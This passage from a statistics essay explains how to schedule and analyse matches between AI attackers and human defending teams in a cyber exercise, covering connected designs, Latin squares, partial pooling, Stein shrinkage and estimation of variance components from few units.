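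Hardy and colleagues give the rule that priors can stabilise an estimate but cannot replace a missing comparison. In Facets, the analyst has to state the assumption that replaces it. Linacre, in *Subsets.txt*, shows how to reconnect separate groups of ratings by declaring that the groups of judges, or the groups of examinees, have the same mean. Assuming that the teams in each block have the same mean ability is reasonable if the organisers assigned teams to blocks at random. If one block holds the professional teams and the other the students, the assumption is false, and the model will attribute part of the professionals' success to weak attackers.

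### What a single meeting hides

Estimating 10 quantities from the rotation's 16 matches leaves 6 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information) for checking the model. An interaction between attackers and defenders would need (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 degrees of freedom, so it cannot be estimated.

Three of those nine degrees of freedom are also indistinguishable from the differences between networks. N1 hosted only four pairings, A1 with D1, A2 with D4, A3 with D3 and A4 with D2. The attackers won three of them, which could reflect a network that was easy to attack or pairings that suited the attackers. Statisticians call such effects aliased, meaning the design gives them the same pattern in the data. The other six degrees of freedom mix the interaction with chance.

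If each pair meets only once and the result is recorded only as a win or a loss, pairing effects can't be distinguished from chance. For example, if attackers had a 90% chance of winning in half of all pairings and a 10% chance in the other half, they would win half of their matches overall, just as they would if every match were a coin toss. A second meeting between each pair would distinguish the two cases, because the second result would match the first 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) with these pairing effects, but only 50% of the time with coin tosses.

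If each pair in the rotation met again one network further on, there would be 32 matches. A model with a separate term for every pair would have 19 unknowns, leaving 13 degrees of freedom, and the pair effects would no longer be confounded with the network effects. An advantage specific to one attacker against one team on one network would still be indistinguishable from chance without a rematch on the same network. Hardy and colleagues had this problem with AI agents. Most combinations of task, model and software in their data had run only once, so they counted any effect specific to the full combination as error.

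Human teams can learn from a first match, which makes a rematch harder to interpret. A team that lost to A3 through a stolen password may have tightened its password rules by the second meeting. If the team then wins, the split results look like luck, even though A3 had a real advantage that the team removed. A term for the round can absorb the teams' average improvement, but not what one team learned about one attacker. The problem is mainly with the defenders, because the operator can restart an AI attacker without any record of the first match. Memory distorts the results most when the rematch is on the same network, which would otherwise be the most statistically informative kind.

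### Separating the spreads

An analyst who only wants to know how much attackers, teams and networks vary needs a different criterion from the rank check. Hardy and colleagues give one based on what pairs of matches have in common. In a random-effects model, the covariance between two matches' logits includes σ_A² if they share an attacker, σ_D² if they share a team, σ_S² if they share a network, and the interaction variance if they share the same attacker–defender pair.

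Each of these components has a table with a row and a column for every match. An entry is 1 if the two matches share the relevant unit and 0 if they don't. The design can separate the components if no table is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose two sets of variances produced the same covariances. Then the tables, each multiplied by the difference between its two variances, would add up to zero. When no table is a weighted sum of the others, this requires every difference to be zero.

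By this criterion, a schedule in which each pair meets only once cannot separate the interaction from chance variation in individual matches. No two matches share a pair, so the table for pairs is identical to the table for chance variation. In a nested schedule, where every attacker has its own team, the tables for attackers and teams are identical, so the data determine only the sum σ_A² + σ_D².

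The two unlinked blocks pass this test but fail the rank check. A1's matches against D1 and D2 share an attacker but not a team, while A1 and A2 both play against D1. An analyst could therefore learn how much attackers differ in general, but not whether A1 is better than A3. Passing the test doesn't make the estimates precise, which is a problem with only four attackers and four teams.

### Weak links

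A schedule may be connected only by a thread. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, worked out how much this costs in a regression with two kinds of unit and equal noise σ² in every result. They measure the strength of the connections by a number called λ₂ (an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the graph), which is 0 if the graph falls apart and close to 0 if removing a few lines would split it. The error variance of the estimate for unit i is then at most

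(σ²/d_i) × (1 + 1/(λ₂h_i)),

where d_i is the number of results for that unit and h_i is an average of how many results its opponents have. The usual approximation is just σ²/d_i. It works when the second bracket is near 1, so having many matches is not enough if one's opponents have met hardly anyone else.

They applied this to 11,945 primary school teachers in North Carolina, where two teachers were linked if they had taught the same pupil. Few teachers changed schools, and λ₂ was 0.0039. The true variance of a teacher's estimate was on average about 2.5 times the usual approximation, so standard errors based on the approximation were about 40% too small. In a British network of 365 occupations, linked by people who had moved between them, λ₂ was 0.33 and the approximate variance was only about 3% too low on average.

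The invented schedules show the same effect on a small scale. For the graph of attackers and teams, λ₂ is 1 in the full rotation, 0 in the two unlinked blocks, and 0.19 after A1 and A3 exchange opponents on N1. If each match produced a score with equal noise instead of a win or a loss, the comparison of A1 and A2 with A3 and A4 would have 2.8 times as much error variance under the exchange as under the rotation, although both schedules use 16 matches.

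Weak links also distort the spreads if the analyst calculates them from the separate fixed-effect estimates. Economists call this limited mobility bias. When few workers change jobs, the estimates for firms are noisy, and the noise makes firms seem to differ more than they do. When a firm's effect is estimated too high, its workers' effects are estimated too low, so the estimates understate how far well-paid workers gather in well-paying firms. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a test on German data in which researchers kept 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the workers. The estimated correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative in the small samples and clearly positive in the large ones.

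The defender's term has a minus sign in the match equation, so errors in the attacker and defender estimates tend to go in the same direction. If luck makes D3 look too strong, it also makes the attackers that met mainly D3 look too strong. In a weakly linked exercise, the estimated differences between teams will therefore be too large, and strong attackers will seem to have been matched with strong teams. Bonhomme and colleagues recommend deleting some of the links at random and repeating the calculation. If the result changes steadily as more links are deleted, the result from the full data is probably biased too. Abowd and McKinney report that well-implemented mixed models avoid this bias because they pull noisy estimates towards the average.

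Long chains have another weakness, which more data can't fix. Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?* that the estimated difference between two firms is a weighted average over all the paths of job moves that connect them. In data from the Veneto region of Italy, paths through at least one firm from a different industry than the two being compared carried 90.3% of the weight on average. Different paths between the same firms also gave significantly different estimates, which would not happen if the effects simply added up. Similarly, an attacker's estimated lead over another can depend on teams that neither of them met. Comparing attackers directly against the same teams is safer, and the rotation allows this for every pair.

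### Schedules that work

If every attacker can meet every team, the natural choice is a Latin square, a square table in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. The invented data set is a Latin square with attackers as rows, teams as columns and networks as entries. Its rank stays at 10 even if the organisers cancel one match.

Not every Latin square suits an exercise that runs in rounds. Ideally, each round would use every attacker, team and network once, so that learning over the rounds affects them all equally. The rotation in the invented data doesn't allow even one such round. This alternative does:

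| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A1 on N1 | A2 on N2 | A3 on N3 | A4 on N4 |
| Round 2 | A2 on N3 | A1 on N4 | A4 on N1 | A3 on N2 |
| Round 3 | A3 on N4 | A4 on N3 | A1 on N2 | A2 on N1 |
| Round 4 | A4 on N2 | A3 on N1 | A2 on N4 | A1 on N3 |

Each attacker still meets each team once and plays each network once. The analyst can now add a term for the round, which uses three of the six spare degrees of freedom, or one if a straight line describes the learning well enough. Organisers should draw lots to decide which real team becomes D1 and which attacker becomes A1.

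Larger exercises can't cross everyone with everyone, but they can learn from exam boards. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all the raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English marked six shared benchmark tapes on top of their normal work. Every set of benchmark tapes the study tried, including smaller sets, connected the raters and examinees at least well enough to put them all on one scale. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend such a shared set when most examinees can have only one rating. Using two raters for every examinee gave smaller standard errors but costs far more.

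The equivalent in a cyber exercise is an anchor defender, a team that meets every attacker and so links attackers that otherwise have no opponent in common. A tape doesn't change when another rater listens to it, but an anchor team gains experience with every match. If the team improves over a year, attackers tested in December will look weaker than equally good ones tested in January. Two anchor teams that play at different times would help expose this drift. An automated defender that doesn't learn could also serve as an anchor, but only if attackers that do well against it also do well against people.

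An AI attacker is closer to a benchmark tape, if the organisers can keep the same model, software and budget. Suppose A5 to A8 play D5 to D8 in a second season, with a new rotation on the same four networks. The two seasons alone are unlinked blocks. Four extra matches, with A1 playing each new team on a different network, connect them and bring the rank to the required 18. The anchor should be of medium ability, because matches against an attacker that always wins or always loses do little to show how the teams differ.

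Shared models and software set-ups connect the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analysed. Of their 54 models, nine appear on all nine benchmarks, and one set-up appears on eight. The ninth benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, shares a set-up only with AssistantBench. When the researchers left AssistantBench out as a test, the Online-Mind2Web set-up lost its connection to the rest.

Matches cancelled during an exercise can break a link in the same way. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to repair the plan. For a live exercise, this means repeating the rank check after every round and, if the rank of the remaining schedule has dropped, using the next free slot for a bridging match.

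## How does partial pooling help when each pair has met only once or twice?

A connected schedule lets the analyst separate the three effects, but with four matches per attacker, luck still strongly affects every estimate. Partial pooling reduces that influence by combining each unit's own results with those of the population it belongs to. The balance between the two depends on the spreads σ_A, σ_D and σ_S. These are hard to estimate from a few units, so suppose for now that the analyst knows them.

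### Three ways to read sixteen matches

Without pooling, the analyst rates each attacker only on its own results. Complete pooling gives every attacker the same rating, the overall success rate of 10 in 16. Partial pooling falls between the two. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, treats all three as one model with different population variances. The variance is infinite for no pooling, zero for complete pooling, and anything in between for partial pooling.

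Here are the three versions for the invented data. The percentages are each attacker's chance of success against an average team on an average network. The last column comes from fitting the full model with all three spreads set to 1 logit.

| | Successes | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 62.5% | 81% |
| A2 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |
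| A3 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 62.5% | 58% |
| A4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 45% |

Partial pooling keeps the attackers in the same order but brings their estimates closer together. In the same fit, the baseline m is 0.59, and D4 is 0.8 logits above the average team, while the other three teams are about 0.3 below average. N2 and N4 are estimated to be about 0.3 logits harder than average, and N1 and N3 about 0.3 easier.

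### The weight on a unit's own matches

If we knew the baseline and the strength of one attacker's opposition exactly, we could work out how far to trust that attacker's record in three steps.

1. A match with success probability p has a variance of p(1−p). Raising the attacker's ability by a small amount δ raises p by p(1−p)δ. The information in the match, written I, is the square of that slope divided by the variance, which is again p(1−p). It is largest for an even match, where it is 0.25.
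2. After n matches, an estimate from the attacker's own record has an error variance of about 1/(nI). The population says that the ability is 0 with a variance of σ².
3. The best average of two uncertain numbers weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the attacker's own record gets nI and the population average gets 1/σ².

The share that goes to the attacker's own record is therefore

w = nI / (nI + 1/σ²) = nIσ² / (1 + nIσ²).

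Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give the same weight as A/(A + D), where A is the variance of the population and D is the error variance of the unit's own estimate. The pooled estimate is w times the unpooled one, and its variance is w/(nI). For even matches, the weights are:

| Matches played | Spread σ = 1 | Spread σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
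| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Partial pooling in the table amounts to adding 4/σ² matches with average results to each attacker's record, where σ is the spread of attacker ability in logits. This adds four matches if the spread is 1 logit and sixteen if it is 0.5, so four results should change our estimate of an attacker less when attackers are more alike.

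These weights are upper limits, for two reasons. First, few matches are even, and a lopsided match carries less information. If an attacker has a 90% chance of winning each time, I is only 0.09 and the weight after four matches drops from 0.50 to 0.26. Second, the formula treats the other effects as known. Suppose an attacker plays its only match against a team and on a network that nobody else has played, and all three spreads are 1. An unexpected win could mean a strong attacker, a weak team, an easy network or luck. Their variances are 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the attacker's weight is one seventh (0.14) instead of one fifth (0.20).

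The rotation largely avoids this second loss in comparisons between attackers, because errors in the team and network estimates affect every attacker about equally.

### What a single meeting contributes

Partial pooling predicts a pair's next result mostly from each side's whole record, and hardly at all from their single meeting. A2 lost its only match against D4, on N1. The fitted model still gives A2 a 57% chance in a rematch. D4's strength outweighs A2's above-average ability and the slight ease of attacking N1, but the baseline of 0.59, which favours attackers in general, is large enough to make A2 the favourite. The lost match is only one of the ten, out of sixteen, that involve A2, D4 or N1.

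An analyst who suspects that some attackers suit some teams can add a term for each pair. With a spread of 0.5 logits among pairs, the table gives a weight of 0.06, so the pair's term keeps about 6% of the evidence from its one match. If the match was even and the attacker won, the term rises by 0.12 logits, which raises the attacker's chance in a rematch from 50% to 53%. A second meeting raises the weight to only 0.11. Pair terms are still worth including because they make the predictions suitably less certain, but one or two matches are too few to treat an individual pair's estimate as a finding.

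Coding benchmarks provide much more data on each pair. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted crossed random effects to AI coding agents, with the language model and its scaffold in place of attacker and defender. The spread among pairs was 0.54 logits, about the same as in the example, but each run covered 500 tasks, and the typical standard error of a run's estimated ability was 0.14 logits. With these values, the formula gives a pair's own result a weight of about 0.94.

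To predict a combination that nobody has played, the analyst adds up the estimates for its parts. A1 met D4 only on N4. On N1, the model gives

0.59 + 0.85 − 0.80 − (−0.27) = 0.91,

which is a 71% chance of success. The pair's own term, if it has no data, is zero. Bulut calculates the uncertainty in the same way, adding the variances of the two estimated effects and then the full variance among pairs. A model or scaffold with no runs at all gets an effect of zero and the full variance of its population. By this rule, A1 would have an 85% chance on N1 against a new team of average strength, but 67% against a team one logit stronger.

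Even with the spreads known and no pair effects, a 95% interval for the 71% estimate runs from under 20% to over 95%. Partial pooling makes good use of the sixteen matches, but they are too few to estimate any one combination precisely.

Pair effects limit the accuracy of these predictions even when the other estimates are good. In simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, Bulut predicted the success rates of pairs that had not run. The predictions missed by about 5 percentage points when the spread among pairs was 0.3 logits and by about 14 when it was 1 logit. Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500 helped little. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 82% to 92% of the time, because six scaffolds were too few to estimate the uncertainty properly. An exercise with four defending teams is likely to have the same problem.

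### An attacker that won every match

A1's perfect record shows why some pooling is necessary. Maximum likelihood, the standard method without pooling, estimates ability as the value that makes the observed results most probable. If the baseline and all the other effects are set to zero for simplicity, the probability of four wins is p⁴, where p is A1's probability of winning once. That is 29% if A1's ability is 1, 82% if it is 3 and 97% if it is 5. The probability keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite.

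Now suppose that A1 comes from a population of attackers with mean 0 and spread 1. Very high abilities explain the four wins slightly better, but they are also rare. The most plausible value is the one where these two considerations balance:

4(1 − p) = a.

The left side is the number of wins minus the expected number, and the right side is the pull toward the population average, which grows with distance from it. The solution is a = 1.04, which gives a 74% chance of success. A1's chance in the table is 81% because the baseline there is 0.59, so even an average attacker would win 64% of the time. Four wins against easier opposition are weaker evidence of ability, so the estimated ability is only 0.85, but the easier opposition also makes the chance of winning higher.

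The 95% interval for the 1.04 estimate runs from about −0.4 to 2.6 logits, or win probabilities of 40% to 93%, so A1 may well be no better than average. In this population, 13% of attackers would win all four matches, so in a group of four there is a 43% chance that at least one does.

The estimate of A1's ability also depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a spread of 0.5, the same four wins give an ability of 0.40, or a 60% chance of winning. With a spread of 2, they give 1.97, or 88%. An analyst who reports A1's ability should therefore report the assumed spread too.

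### Comparing two attackers

If two attackers have each played four even matches, their unpooled estimates each have an error variance of 1, so the standard error of their difference is the square root of 2, or 1.41 logits. Uneven matches make it larger. Partial pooling with a spread of 1 reduces each variance to 0.5 and the standard error of the difference to about 1.0.

Pooling doesn't make it easier to declare a winner, because it shrinks the difference as well as the standard error. A2 won three matches and A4 won one. Without pooling, the gap between them is 2.2 logits, or about 1.6 standard errors. Pooling halves the gap to 1.1 logits, which is 1.1 standard errors. In the full fit, the probability that A1 is stronger than A4 is roughly 94%, but the probability that it is stronger than A2 is only about 70%.

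Partial pooling reduces the error in the estimates. If attacker ability has a spread of 1 and each attacker plays four even matches, the average squared error is 1 without pooling. It is also 1 if the analyst ignores the results and calls every attacker average. Partial pooling cuts it to 0.5.

Pooling can also change the order of attackers that have played different numbers of matches. If one attacker has won 2 of 2 matches and another has won 15 of 20 against the same average opposition, then with a spread of 1 the first gets an ability of 0.68 and the second 0.88. The second ranks higher despite its lower win rate because there is much more evidence behind its record.

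Efron and Morris found a real case of this in rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above expectation, had a standard error of 30 points, and pooling cut its excess to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate, 21% above expectation, had a standard error of only 4 points. It kept an excess of 19% and ranked first after pooling.

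### Stein's result and the baseball averages

The argument so far assumes that the attackers come from a bell curve with a known spread, but pulling estimates together can reduce total error even without that assumption. In 1955, Charles Stein proved that maximum likelihood is "inadmissible" for estimating three or more averages at once, a result that Efron (2013), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, says shocked the statistical world. Inadmissible means that another method's total expected error is never higher and sometimes lower.

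The method that James and Stein published in 1961 pulls every measurement towards a common guess. It pulls harder when the measurements lie close together, since most of their variation is then probably noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the method has a lower total expected squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. Even a bad guess doesn't increase this total, because the measurements then lie far from the guess and the method hardly moves them.

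Efron and Morris tested partial pooling on 18 baseball players, using each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average over the rest of the season. Pooling cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale that gives every player about the same sampling error). For 15 of the 18 players, the pooled estimate was closer to the rest-of-season average than the player's own early average was.

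The pooled estimates kept only 21% of each player's distance from the average, even though each player had batted 45 times. A single even match would get about the same weight if the spread were 1 logit. The weight is so low because major league players are much alike, with an estimated spread of only about 0.17 logits. Estimates for attackers that differ more than that should be pooled less for the same number of results.

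The theorem doesn't strictly cover the sixteen matches, because a handful of wins and losses is far from normally distributed and the errors are unequal. Even if it did, the guaranteed reduction in error would be small with only four attackers. The case for pooling rests more on the assumption that the attackers come from a common population. This is reasonable if they are current AI models given similar tools and budgets, but doubtful if one of them is a decade-old script.

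### When the exceptional attacker matters most

Stein's guarantee applies to the total error, so pooling can still make the estimates for some units worse. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average of the 18 players, .400, and hit .346 over the rest of the season. His pooled estimate was .290, slightly further from the truth than his raw average. Efron and Morris calculated that the expected squared error for a single player could be up to 4.6 times as large with pooling as without it. They had deliberately included Clemente because they knew from other years that he was an exceptional hitter.

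Exceptional attackers may be the reason for holding a security exercise, but partial pooling can underestimate them. Suppose an attacker's true ability is 2 logits, two standard deviations above average, which gives it an 88% chance of success against average opposition. If it wins all four of its matches against such opposition, its estimated ability is only 1.04 logits, which corresponds to a 74% chance of success. No attacker can get a higher estimate from four such matches, so an organisation that plans its defences around the pooled estimate would always underestimate this attacker. The estimate would take 17 straight wins to reach 2 logits.

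The decision should rest on the probability that the attacker's ability is above some worrying level, rather than on the best estimate of that ability. Before any matches, the chance that a given attacker has an ability above 2 is about 2%. After four wins out of four it is 12%, which may well justify more tests even though the best estimate looks moderate. The raw record is not a better guide to danger than the estimate, because most attackers with four wins out of four are not two spreads above average.

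The same compression appears in a football league with far more data. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results* (Baio and Blangiardo, 2009) gives each team one number for attack and one for defence. The logarithm of a team's scoring rate is its attack number plus the opponent's defence number, plus a bonus for playing at home. The attack numbers come from one bell curve and the defence numbers from another. Every pair of teams meets only twice a season, so nearly all the information about a pairing comes from the two teams' other games, as in a cyber exercise.

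For the Italian Serie A in 2005–06, the fitted model reproduced the middle of the table well. Chievo had 54 points, against 55 in the median simulated season. The model gave too few points to the top team, Juventus, which had 91 against 76 in the simulations, and too many to the bottom team, Treviso, which had 21 against 35.

A good model should produce part of this gap, because luck alone moves a team's total by 7 or 8 points over 38 games, and the teams at the ends of a table have usually had more than their share of good or bad luck. But the researchers concluded that the model also shrank real differences between teams, a fault they called overshrinkage. This can happen when most teams are much alike and a few are far better or worse. A single bell curve has only one spread, which is then too wide for the middle teams and too narrow for the extreme ones.

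### Remedies for over-shrinkage

*Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results* (Baio and Blangiardo, 2010) replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several groups, each with its own average. The model pulls a top team's estimate mainly towards those of other top teams, and it fitted the results better. But the football data had 18 or 20 teams with more than thirty games each. Four attackers with four matches each are too few to show whether the population's distribution has one peak or two.

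A simpler change is to replace the population's bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, usually a t distribution, so that extreme abilities are rare but not nearly impossible. With 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale, the t distribution raises the estimate for an attacker with 20 straight wins from 2.13 to 2.76 logits, which raises the win probability from 89% to 94%. For an attacker with four straight wins, the estimate rises only from 1.04 to 1.06. Heavier tails therefore reduce the pull toward the average mainly for attackers with long winning records.

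Efron and Morris limited the pull by not letting any estimate move more than a set distance from the raw one. A limit of 0.68 standard errors brought Clemente's estimate to .351, close to his true .346, and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. But it made some other estimates less accurate. Thurman Munson started at .178 and went on to hit .316. The full pull gave him .244, and the limited one gave him .218. Efron and Morris knew about Clemente from earlier seasons, but the players' early averages alone could not show that his start reflected skill and Munson's reflected bad luck.

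Such information can go into the statistical model as a group predictor. Suppose that the attackers belong to two generations of AI model, one averaging 0.8 logits above zero and the other 0.8 below, with a spread of 0.6 within each. Four wins then give a newer AI model an estimated ability of 1.15, or a 76% chance of winning, but give an older one −0.06, or 49%. The predictor helps avoid underestimating attackers that are dangerous for a known reason. The lower estimate for older AI models is right if they are in fact weaker, but it would hide one with unusually good attack software more thoroughly than pooling without the predictor.

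If one attacker is the main concern, the analyst can give it a fixed effect and leave the others random. Its estimate then no longer depends on how strong the other attackers are, although it still benefits from pooled estimates of the teams and networks. If the attacker has a perfect record, its estimate needs some correction to stay finite. Varewyck and Vansteelandt (2014) faced this problem when comparing hospitals, some with very few patients, and tried both random effects and fixed effects with Firth's correction. In the simplest case, Firth's correction adds half a win and half a loss. A1's record becomes 4.5 to 0.5, which gives an estimate of 2.2 logits, or a 90% win rate, with a standard error of about 1.7 logits.

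That estimate avoids the pull towards the average, but it is so imprecise that almost any value remains plausible. It is also fair only if the organisers name the attacker before the exercise. If they wait for the results and give a fixed effect to whichever attacker won most, they will often pick the luckiest one and leave its estimate uncorrected for luck.

A check for outliers suits an attacker that nobody suspected in advance. Health statisticians use such checks for hospitals, and Jones describes ways to identify unusual performance within a hierarchical model. The analyst fits the model without the attacker in question and estimates how often a new member of the population would do as well. A new member would win four out of four average matches 13% of the time, so A1's four wins give no reason to think it lies outside the population. Ten straight wins would be better evidence, and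 the most efficient way to get better evidence is to give A1 more matches against the strongest team.

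## How are the spreads estimated from a handful of attackers and defenders?

The calculations so far took the spreads σ_A, σ_D and σ_S as known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from the same few matches, and four attackers or four teams provide very little information about a spread.

Even if we knew the exact abilities of four attackers, and their standard deviation was 1 logit, we still wouldn't know σ, the standard deviation of the population they came from. For draws from a bell curve, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and lies between 0.216 and 9.35 in 95% of samples. The 95% interval for σ is therefore √(3/9.35) = 0.57 to √(3/0.216) = 3.7 times the sample value. After four even matches, the weight on an attacker's own record would be 0.24 at the lower end and 0.93 at the upper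 end. With 16 units, the number of teams in Locked Shields, the interval narrows to 0.74–1.55 times the sample value.

We observe only wins and losses, not the abilities themselves, which makes the problem worse. If we ignore the teams and networks in the invented data, the attackers' totals of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from sixteen matches fit best with a spread of about 0.8 logits. But the same results would be nearly 90% as probable with a spread of 0, and more than 60% as probable with a spread of 2, so we can barely tell identical attackers from very unequal ones.

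### Estimating every effect as a fixed number

Joint maximum likelihood doesn't estimate spreads. It treats every attacker, team and network as a fixed unknown and finds the values that make the results most probable. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that the resulting estimates can be wrong when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Suppose a laboratory measures many objects twice each, then estimates every object's size together with the variance of the instrument's errors. The estimated variance approaches half its true value as the laboratory measures more objects. This happens because each pair of measurements lies closer to its own average than to the object's true size, so the errors look too small.

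Erling Andersen found the same fault in a Rasch model with two questions. In terms of matches, suppose many attackers play N1 and N2 once each against equally strong teams, and N2 is one logit harder. Among attackers that win exactly one match, 73% win it on N1, as the earlier example of sufficiency showed. Joint maximum likelihood places each of these attackers midway between the two difficulties, where the expected number of wins is one. Each attacker is therefore half the estimated gap above N1. A 73% chance of winning there corresponds to 1 logit, so the estimated gap is 2 logits, twice its true size. Adding more attackers doesn't reduce this error.

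This happens because the method ignores the part luck plays in each total. According to del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, in *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, the estimates are identical to those from a model in which everyone with the same total has the same ability. The paper also describes Andersen's correction for a test of k questions, which multiplies the estimated difficulties by (k−1)/k. That halves the gap for two questions and reduces it by a quarter for four.

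Winsteps' *Estimation bias correction* still defends the method, arguing that it works under almost all conditions and that its bias is usually smaller than the standard errors. That is a fair defence for long exams. Shelby Haberman proved in 1977 that the estimates are consistent if the numbers of people and questions both grow and everyone answers every question. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) recounts this result and extends the theory to data with many missing answers.

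On the 16 invented matches, however, joint maximum likelihood fails. One set of values that predicts every result correctly has m = 0; abilities of 6 for A1, 2 for A2, and 0 for A3 and A4; strengths of 4 for D4 and 0 for the other teams; and difficulties of −1 for N1 and N3 and +1 for N2 and N4. The logit is then at least 1 in every match the attacker won and at most −1 in every match it lost. Multiplying all these values by ten brings every prediction close to certainty, and larger multiples bring it closer still. The best-fitting values are therefore infinite, a problem statisticians call separation.

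Conditional likelihood fixes part of this problem. It uses only comparisons in which the abilities cancel out, such as the odds that an attacker's single win came on N1. In the two-network example those odds are 2.7 to 1, and their logarithm is 1, the correct gap. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) lists conditional likelihood as one of the two usual remedies. Newer methods, such as the one in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024), are also meant to estimate question difficulties when each person answers only a handful of questions.

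An exam board mostly wants those difficulties, but the organiser of a live exercise also wants the attackers' abilities. Conditional likelihood removes those abilities, along with any information about their spread. It also discards a lot of data. In the invented data, only three arrangements of the ten wins give every attacker and every team its actual total. The method estimates the networks' difficulties only from which of these three occurred, and the best-fitting difficulties are again infinite.

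### Averaging over the unknown effects

The other usual remedy is to treat the effects as random. For any proposed baseline and spreads, the software calculates the probability of the 16 results, averaged over all the abilities, strengths and difficulties that those values could produce. It then chooses the baseline and spreads with the highest average probability. This method, marginal maximum likelihood, has only four unknowns, however many attackers take part.

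The averaging is hard because every match in a crossed design shares units with other matches, so the average is a single integral over all twelve effects. If each team met only one attacker, the integral would split into small separate parts. *The subset argument and consistency of MLE in GLMM* (Jiang, 2013) describes a famous salamander mating experiment. It has the same structure as an attack exercise, since each animal met several partners, and half of the pairs met twice and the rest once. For years, statisticians used these data to test almost every new algorithm for crossed models.

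The lme4 package uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most plausible set of effects and replaces the function around that peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. The package also offers a more accurate method, adaptive quadrature, which evaluates the function at several points. But *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) reports that lme4 uses adaptive quadrature only for one-dimensional random effects, so it can't be used for the match model.

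The Laplace approximation's error is easiest to see with one attacker that wins its only match against average opposition. With a baseline of 0, the average probability of that win is 50% whatever the spread, because good and bad attackers balance out, so the result contains no information about the spread. The approximation gives 49.6% for a spread of 1 and 47.7% for a spread of 3, which makes the win look like slight evidence for a small spread. These errors add up over many attackers with few matches each.

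*Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias in simulations with two crossed factors. In the most difficult setting, units of one kind had only about two to four results each, while units of the other kind had dozens or hundreds. The Laplace estimate of the first kind's spread was substantially biased, and the bias shrank only slowly as the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 results. Most attackers in a live exercise would also have only about two to four matches each.

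Their own method replaces the large integral with three simpler fits. One ignores all the random effects, one includes only the row effects (say, attackers) and one includes only the column effects (defenders). Leaving out an effect makes the others look smaller by a known factor, so the researchers can convert the three sets of estimates into those for the full model. Each remaining integral has one dimension. The method still underestimated both spreads when it evaluated each integral at a single point, which amounts to the Laplace approximation, but the bias disappeared with five points. The researchers applied the method to about five million observations from the clothing company Stitch Fix, where the usual integral would have had more than 700,000 dimensions.

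A small exercise is better analysed without the shortcut, since modern Bayesian software can handle the full integral. But computing the integral more accurately doesn't add information about the spread. Bellio and colleagues point out that even if the effects were directly visible, the error in a variance component would depend on the number of units of that kind. A thousand matches between the same four teams would measure those teams very well, but would leave the spread of teams in general as uncertain as in the opening example.

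The theory of crossed models supports similar advice. Until 2013, nobody had proved that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true baseline in a crossed logistic model, even when both spreads are known and only the baseline is unknown. Standard proofs rely on independent data, and matches that share an attacker or a team are not independent. Jiang solved this with a subset of the matches in which no two share a unit, such as A1 against D1, A2 against D2 and so on. These matches are independent, so with enough of them any wrong baseline becomes far less probable than the right one. He then showed that the probability of the remaining matches reversing this shrinks to zero. The proof requires the numbers of both attackers and teams to grow, so it doesn't cover an exercise that keeps adding attackers but always uses the same four teams.

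### When the estimated spread is exactly zero

Luck alone makes totals differ, so the software attributes only differences larger than luck would produce to real variation between units. If every invented match had the same 62.5% chance of success, the squared deviations of four totals from 2.5 would add up to 3.75 on average. The actual sums are 5.0 for the attackers, 3.0 for the teams and 1.0 for the networks. The best-fitting spread, if we analyse one kind of unit at a time, is therefore above zero for attackers and exactly zero for teams and networks.

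Statisticians call a fit singular when it estimates a spread as zero. Partial pooling then becomes complete pooling. With σ_D at zero, D4 gets the same strength as the other three teams, although it came out 0.8 logits above average when all the spreads were set to 1. Predictions for a new team also look too certain, because the model assumes that teams don't differ. Recent versions of lme4 print a one-line message about singular fits, but the rest of the output looks normal.

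An estimated spread of zero is weak evidence that the units are alike. Suppose four attackers each play four matches against average opposition, with a baseline of 0. If the true spread is 1 logit, maximum likelihood still estimates it as exactly zero about 45% of the time, compared with about 70% if the attackers are identical. An analyst who drops the team effect because its estimated spread is zero will therefore often drop a real effect.

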